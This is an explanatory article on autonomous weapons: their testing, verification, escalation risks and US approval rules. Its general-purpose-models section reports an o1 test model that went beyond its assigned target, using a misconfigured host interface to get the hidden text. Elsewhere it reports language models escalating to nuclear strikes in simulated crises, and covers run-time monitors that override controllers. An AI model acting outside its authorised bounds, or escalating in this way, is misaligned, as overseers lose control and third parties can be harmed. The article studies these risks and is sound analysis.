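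A crew supervising the drone might have learned from experience to distrust it near sawmills, where stacked logs look like rocket tubes. After the update, it may handle sawmills well but start misreading car parks. The crew's knowledge of when to overrule it would then be out of date, and may lead them to reject good decisions as well as accept bad ones.

A small experiment on software that corrects errors in quantum computers shows how fixing one weakness can expose another. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that after retraining, successful attacks on the software's weakest point fell from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker then found another point, which accounted for most of that attacker's successes. The software's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from about 96% to 94.5%.

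Hand-written changes can also have side effects. KataGo's rule against early passing defeated the first attack completely, but the patched version won only 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both played without exploration. That loss of strength matters little in a board game, but engineers working on a weapon would want to know which situations it had become worse at handling, and they could not learn that from the total score.

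Updating another part of a weapon can affect its classifier even if the classifier's software stays the same. If the army fits a sharper camera, for example, the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on, which is a distribution shift.

### Two systems that both work as designed

Weapons on opposite sides can also produce a result neither side wanted, even when both work properly. Suppose country A sends drones along a disputed border with instructions to approach any unidentified aircraft. Country B's air-defence software turns on its targeting radar when a drone comes near. A's drones treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack and fire at it. Each instruction is defensible by itself, but together they can turn a routine patrol into an exchange of fire before anyone in either government has decided to attack.

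Such exchanges can grow even when one side tries to calm them. Suppose A's software answers each hostile act with one *a* times as severe, and B's software answers with one *b* times as severe. Every full exchange multiplies the severity by *ab*, so the conflict grows if *ab* is greater than 1, even if one of the two numbers is less than 1, and fades if *ab* is less than 1.

If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.9, the product is 1.08 and the severity doubles in about nine exchanges, although B always responds less harshly than A. If B's engineers had set *b* to 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and the fighting would die down. They cannot know how low to set *b* without knowing *a*.

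Both armies have good reason to keep such details secret. Wang and colleagues found ways to defeat KataGo using only the ability to query its network, and a rival with access to a weapon's software could do the same. Engineers can test their weapon against an imitation of the rival's, but the imitation will reflect their own assumptions, and the rival may update the real software soon after the test.

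### The 2010 flash crash

Fast programs responding to one another have already disrupted financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

1. In a nervous market, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and took no account of the price.
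2. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them rapidly among themselves.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers and the price was falling.
4. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then began to recover.

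The fund's program followed its owner's instructions, which assumed that high trading volume meant the market could absorb large sales. This is normally true, but it failed when other programs created volume without lasting demand. American authorities later prosecuted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but his case shows that accidental interactions between programs and deliberate deception can occur at the same time.

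Scharre and others have called the military equivalent a "flash war". It would lack some of the market's protections. The exchange could pause everyone's trading at once, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can pause both sides' weapons or cancel a missile strike. Trading programs also interact every working day, which gives their owners constant practice, while two countries' weapons may interact for the first time in a crisis.

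In other ways, war is less prone to this kind of runaway reaction. Drones have to fly to their targets and can run out of ammunition, so a clash between them will often be slower and more limited than a burst of computer trading. And a border skirmish becomes a war only if commanders or governments respond by sending more forces. The analogy with computer trading fits cyber and missile defence best, because people have the least time to step in there.

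### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that explored how people might handle this risk. Human players directed national forces in an imagined future conflict in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The players could change their systems' level of autonomy, and used these settings to signal resolve.

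The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. A government that puts its own people in danger shows that it is serious, whereas it loses little if a drone is destroyed.

The game is evidence that unintended escalation is plausible, but it does not measure how likely escalation is. The organisers had to decide how the machines would behave, and the game did not include any real opponent's software. Different players might also have set their systems more cautiously.

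### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since run crisis games in which large language models play the role of governments. No model in these games controls a weapon, so the results apply mainly to the use of AI to advise commanders and political leaders. But they also show how models with conflicting goals respond to one another.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary countries and had a single language model play all of them in each run. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. They tested five models from 2023, running each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

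All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that could predict these jumps. Most models built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

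The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions and GPT-4-Base in 7%. GPT-4-Base is a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers included this version, which no armed force would sensibly choose as an adviser, partly because users can strip safety training from other models.

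Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. It had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human and simulated players in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

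The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players. Changing a player's background and personal preferences did not change the models' behaviour as it should have. A planner who used such a simulation to rehearse a crisis might therefore learn more about the simulation's set-up than about how a particular group of officials would act.

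In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think that findings like these have caused too much alarm. They repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried simple changes that any user could make. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero lowered the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking it to think privately about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes.

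Adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words more than halved the score, which shows that a user has considerable control and that the model is sensitive to small changes in its prompt. The countries still escalated over the 14 days with the improved settings. The experiment covered only one model and one scenario. It also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so an adviser that avoids war by always giving way would do well.

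In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the two models in a game predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the model whose choice had been replaced knew this.

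At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a scenario had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four games against the other models, but it won six of eight with one. Its typical peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, just below the maximum of 1,000. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might also have expected it to remain restrained, because of the same distribution shift.

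All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of attack or a final warning, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. A limit on what a model will choose therefore does not fully protect against escalation if the model chooses actions just short of that limit and something else can escalate them further.

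Payne acknowledges that the states and victory conditions were artificial. The models may have escalated partly because they were cast as risk-taking leaders or told that an opportunity might not return. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of other scenario details. Each pair of different models played only six games. The rates of nuclear use are a poor forecast of a real crisis, but the change in GPT-5.2's behavior is a good reason to test models under many kinds of pressure. More such tests are appearing, including *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also covers proliferation and arms control.

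### General-purpose models and narrow software

General-purpose models can also surprise their users by pursuing a goal in a way that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an early example. Testers asked a model to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model found a badly configured control interface on the computer that hosted the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program and read out the text. OpenAI regarded this as harmless troubleshooting, but the model had gone outside the system it was supposed to attack. In a military operation, a similar shortcut might cross a boundary that commanders had set for legal or political reasons.

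The narrow, well-bounded software that Horowitz and Kahn want on weapons avoids this problem. The launcher classifier can produce only a label and a score, so it cannot take over another computer, however badly it misreads an image. They add in their Council on Foreign Relations article that a language model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that a weapon works.

However, narrow software can still behave unexpectedly for other reasons. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, yet it lost games that an amateur would have won. Likewise, the launcher classifier can mark a fire engine as a target while performing only its intended task. If the drone then fires without human approval, the software's narrowness does not reduce the harm to the people in the fire engine.

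An army could also keep the drone's own software simple but use a language model at headquarters to decide where the drone should search or which type of vehicle it should attack. If the model made a mistake, the drone would carry it out even though the drone's own software worked as designed.

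## What testing, proof and operating limits can guarantee

Before an army fields the launcher drone, its engineers can run trials, prove mathematical statements about its software, or build in limits on where and when it may attack. Trials estimate the risk under known conditions, while a proof or a built-in limit can rule out particular mistakes. All three depend on assumptions about the battlefield, and an enemy has reason to make them false.

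### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Let *p* be the chance that the drone attacks the wrong object in any one trial. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* need enough trials that a drone with a rate of *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

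1. The requirement is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05).
3. Dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).
4. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
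|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 82 years |

A test plan that allows one failure needs more trials than a plan that allows none, about 47,000 to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Even that rate is not especially strict, since a force that made 1,000 attacks a day would expect a wrongful one every ten days on average.

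Independent trials are hard to obtain. Testers could collect 30,000 images from 100 flights in a few days, but images from the same flight share the weather, the light and often the vehicles. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of images per flight and *r* is the correlation between results within a flight. With 300 images per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 970 independent trials, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 320.

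The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of missions take place in fog, where the drone makes a wrongful attack 5% of the time, and the testers never flew it in fog. Fog alone then causes an average of one wrongful attack in every 2,000 missions, five times the rate that 30,000 error-free trials in clear weather seemed to rule out.

Testers can add fog to the trials if they think of it. An enemy is harder to test for, because *p* is an average over the situations the drone meets, and the enemy can change those situations. If launcher crews learn to build a decoy that the classifier always mistakes for a launcher, the drone will fail every time it meets one, however many trials it has passed.

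Testers can play the enemy and look for inputs that fool the drone. Each weakness they find is useful, but finding none proves little, because they may have searched badly and the enemy may search for longer. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) rejects the common inference that a model must be robust because an attack on it failed.

After an update, the old trials strictly apply only to software that the army no longer uses. Engineers can run the recorded images through the new version overnight and look for changed answers. This catches new mistakes on those images, but not mistakes on images that nobody recorded. A unit that updates its drones every month cannot fit in 300 days of trials for each version.

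### What simulation adds

Simulated trials are cheap enough to run by the million, and no one is hurt if the software fires at the wrong target. Engineers can also simulate events that are too rare or dangerous for a test range, such as thirty drones losing their radio links at once.

ACAS Xu, which tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, went through such trials. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that its testing included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had ended safely, the 3/*p* rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 500,000 for encounters like the simulated ones.

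Testers need real trials to find out whether real encounters are like the simulated ones. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate of cases in which the real drone fails but its simulated copy does not. To show that this second rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would again need about 30,000 real flights, each paired with a simulated copy.

A few dozen flights may expose a bad simulator if testers compare the drone's predicted position, speed and camera image with the real ones, rather than recording only success or failure. This works best for the flight itself, which follows well-understood physics. Mud, smoke and camouflage netting are harder to simulate, and an enemy's future tactics are harder still.

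### What a proof about a neural network covers

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a proof covers every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one. An engineer states a property, and verification software searches the region for an input that breaks it. Showing that no such input exists proves the property, and finding one gives the engineer a concrete mistake to study.

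ACAS Xu became the standard example. Its original design looked up each instruction in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight computers. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

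Each network also contains 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which units pass numbers on and which block them reduces the network to linear equations that a standard algorithm can check. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, such combinations. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, starts without fixing any units and splits a unit into its two cases only if it repeatedly has to correct that unit's values. In their experiments, most units never needed splitting.

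Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four, using about 110 hours of computing. It also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining.

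Another property turned out to be false for 35 networks, but the researchers judged their behavior acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property did not allow for. This mistake was harmless because it made the property too strict. If it had made the property too loose, Reluplex would have proved the property and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

These properties each concern a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of them and depends on how the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022) studied the whole process in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every way two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether the system could have led them there from outside its operating range.

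They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with its advice, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line, but still found cases in which the original networks allowed a collision. These networks were an early prototype, so the result is little evidence about the safety of any system in service. It shows, however, that a controller can fail at its purpose even when many of its properties have been correctly proved.

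### How large a network engineers can verify

Checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore often use shortcuts that track only the range of each number inside the network. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs can each be anything from −1 to 1, so their sum and their difference can each be anything from −2 to 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives twice the first input, so the result must also lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks the ranges separately doesn't account for the relation between the sum and the difference, so it calculates a range of −4 to 4.

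The range is wider than the true one but always contains it, so a proof based on it is still valid. However, the extra width often makes the result inconclusive. The verifier can then split the region into smaller pieces and try again, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

An annual competition indicates the current scale of neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still includes the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each. It also includes two vision transformers, a modern type of image classifier, with 68,000 to 76,000. Their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, which left them able to label only about 60% of small pictures correctly. The task for these transformers is to prove that a picture's label stays the same if every pixel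 changes by at most one brightness step out of 255.

Verification can work on larger networks if the question is narrow enough. The competition includes a classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. *Veriphi* (2026) applied its method to a 106-million-parameter model that plans aircraft-parts logistics for Airbus, and verified that 4 of 10 sampled plans would still meet their constraints if details such as demand shifted by up to 5%.

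Verifiers can also be wrong. When scoring them, Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. Computers round numbers, so a property that holds in exact arithmetic may fail on the chip that controls the aircraft. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules on rounding in 2026 because two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct under the old ones.

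### Why "this is a lawful target" is not a provable property

Engineers might prove that the launcher drone's classifier gives a particular photograph of a launcher the same label when the brightness changes a little. But the army wants to know that the drone labels something a launcher only when it is one. To prove that, someone would have to write a formula that picks out every possible image of a launcher and no others, and that formula could replace the classifier.

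A lawful target is harder to define than a launcher. Whether the drone may lawfully attack a real launcher depends partly on facts that its camera cannot record, such as whether the crew has surrendered, whether a family is sheltering in the next building, and how much military advantage the attack would bring. Identical images could therefore show a lawful target in one case and an unlawful target in another. Faster verifiers would not solve this problem, because a property that mentions only the image and the label cannot distinguish the two cases.

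One could try to include the missing facts in a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which is generally hopeful about proofs of safety, considers the easier problem of guaranteeing that an AI system never gives harmful advice. It concludes that this would require a very detailed world model, because harm depends on many facts in complicated ways. A model of a battlefield would also have to be correct at the moment of the attack.

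Software that translates a commander's plain-language rules into formulas can get their meaning wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys work in which automatic translations into one formal planning language had correct grammar 96% of the time but the right meaning only 25 to 34% of the time. A verifier checks a system against the formula it is given, so it would not detect that the formula misstates the commander's rules.

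Engineers can write rules about coordinates, times and signals. For example, they can require that the warhead never arms outside a given rectangle, after 14:00, or once an abort signal has arrived. A small conventional program can enforce these rules. Proofs of conventional software are well established, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites successful ones for a compiler and for the core of an operating system.

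### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

Run-time assurance puts this idea into practice. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A simple monitor hands control to a trusted backup when the system is about to break a safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this lets engineers design the safety mechanism separately and optimize the complex controller for performance. They have to trust only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism.

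The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the best-known example. It compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It uses no machine learning. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. The laboratory helped to develop the system, but the surviving pilots are unusually direct evidence that it works.

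In September 2024 researchers tested a gentler form of override on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI software had flown in the dogfights of 2023. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that constantly checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to a safe state without breaking a limit. The pilot has full control while the margin is large, and the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre as the margin shrinks. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and area.

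The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the permitted area. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the researchers' model assumed. Fourteen successes alone can rule out only a failure rate above about 19%, so confidence in the system rests mainly on the mathematics, which describes a simplified aircraft. Singletary and colleagues also found that the software intervened well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

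The backup does not always have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions within the group, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

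The natural backup for a weapon is to hold fire. This works for the launcher drone, since little is lost if it flies on, but not for a ship's gun facing an incoming missile.

The monitor must also be able to measure what it guards against. It can easily measure height above the ground, but to tell whether a vehicle is a fire engine, it would have to do the same task that the classifier gets wrong. A second classifier could check the first. If each made a mistake on 1% of images and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1 in 10,000. But classifiers trained on similar images tend to share their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

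### What limits on area, time and target cost

The monitor can still limit the damage that a mistaken classifier does. Suppose the drone searches 100 square kilometres containing one launcher and 200 civilian vehicles. As before, the classifier recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. A full search then produces two false alarms on average and has a 95% chance of finding the launcher. If the commander confines the drone to a tenth of the area, chosen at random, the expected harm and benefit both fall by 90%, to 0.2 false alarms and a 9.5% chance of finding the launcher.

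A well-chosen search area gives much better results. If scouts report a 60% chance that the launcher is in a wood of 10 square kilometres with only four civilian vehicles, the drone has a 57% chance of finding it and produces 0.04 false alarms on average. The improvement comes from the commander's information about the area, and the operating limit keeps the drone inside it.

Such knowledge goes out of date, which is the reason to limit operating time as well. Suppose the commander has checked that a stretch of road is empty, and that a civilian car turns into it every two hours on average. The chance that at least one car has arrived is 8% after ten minutes and 39% after an hour. But a drone that must stop searching after ten minutes will miss any launcher that comes out of hiding later.

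Limits on the type of target work best when few civilian objects resemble the target, as with missiles flying at a warship. An enemy who learns the limit can exploit it, for example by switching off a radar when a radar-hunting munition is overhead. This still helps the attacker, because a radar that is off cannot guide missiles.

Every limit depends on a measurement that can fail. Both sides in the war in Ukraine feed false satellite coordinates to the other's weapons, and a drone with the wrong coordinates will keep to the wrong area. Engineers can allow for this by drawing the boundary further in. If the drone's position may be wrong by 500 metres, a search area 2 kilometres square shrinks to 1 kilometre square, a quarter of the original area.

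### Testing AI agents for command

The methods described so far suit a weapon with a fixed job. The Pentagon is also buying AI agents for command. These systems are built on general-purpose models, and they choose their own steps, use other software and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, which will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

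In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can keep such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, including that testers can specify the system's inputs and that its behaviour is repeatable. They judge that agents weaken all eight. An agent decides which sources to consult, so testers cannot list its inputs beforehand. It also accumulates memories, so an agent that passed in March will be different in April even if nobody has updated it.

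Errors also build up over a series of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. In practice, each step's output becomes the next step's input, so the steps are not independent and the actual rate may differ.

Richard and colleagues think that existing methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that narrower claims may be within reach as the methods mature. Testers might establish that an agent stays within a defined mission, obeys constraints that software enforces at runtime, and behaves differently from run to run only by a known amount. The evidence would be valid only until a set date, and the decision to keep using the system would have to be made repeatedly.

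The study is based on a review of documents and some interviews with experts, and it did not test an agent. It also does not address whether people can supervise these systems. It excludes rule-based systems and ordinary classifiers, so its pessimistic conclusions do not necessarily apply to the launcher drone.

### Whether people are any more predictable

A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly object that nobody puts a soldier through 30,000 trials, even though soldiers tire, panic and misidentify targets. If software makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, an army that waits for a guarantee will cause avoidable deaths.

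The objection is strong in principle when applied to error rates. If trained gunners wrongly fired in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, an army could feasibly show with 95% confidence that software had a lower rate, since this would take only about 3,000 trials without a failure. But the gunners and the software would have to face the same encounters, with the same time pressure and false information, and the comparison would have to count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks. DARPA's simulated dogfights measured who won, and the Air Force's planning experiments measured the speed and quality of plans, so neither provides the figures needed for this comparison.

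An examiner can also learn more from a short test of a person than from a short test of a classifier. If a gunner recognises fire engines on a sunny day, the examiner can assume that she will recognise them in light snow, because people see in broadly similar ways. The same assumption can fail badly for software, as when the Go program KataGo missed a trap that amateurs spot. The difference is one of degree, because people under fire also behave in ways that no examiner saw in training.

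**Failures across a fleet.** Average error rates don't show whether mistakes happen together. If 1,000 gunners each make a serious mistake on one day in 1,000, independently of one another, the army averages one mistake a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If 1,000 drones run identical software and all fail together on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but the mistakes come 1,000 at a time, nearly three years apart on average. A failure on that scale could start a war, and there would be no smaller accidents beforehand that might have warned anyone.

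Human errors also cluster. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked under the same rules and had all learned to trust the system, so retraining one crew would not have protected aircraft from the others. With identical software, by contrast, engineers who find a fault can correct it in every drone at once. Running different software on different drones would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but engineers would have to test each version separately.

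**Accountability.** An army can question a soldier, retrain him or put him on trial, and the prospect of this may make him more careful. None of this works on a drone. However, investigators can replay a drone's recorded images through the same software as often as they like, which is impossible with a gunner's memory. They may learn that the software misidentified a fire engine as a launcher, but not why.

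The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, so holding only them to account would miss the part played by the people who wrote those rules and designed the training. For an autonomous weapon, nearly all the responsibility lies with the people who designed it, tested it, set its limits and launched it. If a drone that passed 30,000 trials in clear weather attacks a bus in fog, investigators can ask who left fog out of the tests and who sent the drone into it.

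## How autonomous weapons are approved, and the pressure to approve them faster

Before American troops could use the imaginary launcher drone, senior Pentagon officials would have to approve it twice. Directive 3000.09 lists what they must check. It does not ban any kind of weapon, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Since 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the office that oversees weapon testing and pressed officials to approve AI and counter-drone systems faster. President Trump has also ordered a new version of the Directive.

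### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless it falls under an exemption. The version of the Directive that the US Department of Defense issued in January 2023 exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets
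- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The ship's close-in gun is exempt from approval because its crew supervises it and it fires at incoming missiles, and the Bumblebee is exempt because a person picks its target. The radar-hunting munition and the launcher drone would need approval. A sentry robot that chose by itself to fire at people would too, even with a guard watching, because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to those that target objects.

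Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary tests and a legal review. Commanders also need specific approval to use one in a way that the exemptions do not cover, such as firing a homing missile without first choosing a target.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The Directive does not specify how much change requires a new review. Retraining the launcher drone on winter pictures would change its algorithm and the surroundings it is prepared for, but someone has to judge whether the difference is substantial. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) asked the Pentagon to clarify who decides that a weapon needs a review. A working group of officials can advise on this, but only when a service or agency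 asks.

### What officials check before they sign

The first review comes before "formal development", which starts once engineers have a preliminary design. The second comes before "fielding", which means operational use. Engineers can therefore build early prototypes without senior approval, but a prototype that troops take on operations counts as fielded.

Three officials must agree each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They look at many of the same subjects twice, first as plans and then as results:

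| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training let them exercise it |
| Failures | The design keeps their probability and consequences low | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
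| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the weapon will follow them |

The first review also covers the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Officials check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for more input. By the second review, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

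These checks address many of the ways the launcher drone could fail, but the Directive sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, without stating any. One set of reviewers could accept 300 failure-free trials and another could insist on 30,000. Some flexibility makes sense, because the Directive ties the standard of testing to the harm a mistaken attack could do, which is greater for a drone that roams over towns than for a gun that shoots at missiles. But without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers have lowered the standard to meet a deadline.

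Any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and obey the law of war. The Directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers.

The Pentagon does not disclose how often it uses these procedures. In January 2023 an official told campaign groups that he could not comment on individual weapons, and Human Rights Watch noted that no weapon was publicly known to have gone through senior review since the rules began in 2012. Nine months later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still unwilling to discuss the subject. The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

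Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the new version imposed no major new limits and mainly made a vague process clear enough for officials to follow. The Arms Control Association concluded that clearer requirements also give developers a road map to approval. A clear procedure can still improve safety, because a team that knows it must show realistic test results has a reason to plan the tests early.

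### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The Directive's main test is whether a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, who should exercise it or when. An officer who studies scouts' reports before sending the launcher drone into a wood is exercising judgment, and so is an operator who looks at each vehicle before the drone attacks. The second arrangement gives people far more control, but either could meet the test.

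Even officers responsible for such weapons have misread the policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said it required the military to keep a person in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was wrong. The 2012 version, then in force, had no such requirement, and the 2023 version did not add one. In 2026 a Pentagon official in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still cited the Directive as maintaining that an operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, which is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop.

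Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. A fixed rule that a person must approve every shot would have made the ship's gun useless. But this flexibility also lets a later administration accept much less human control without changing the text.

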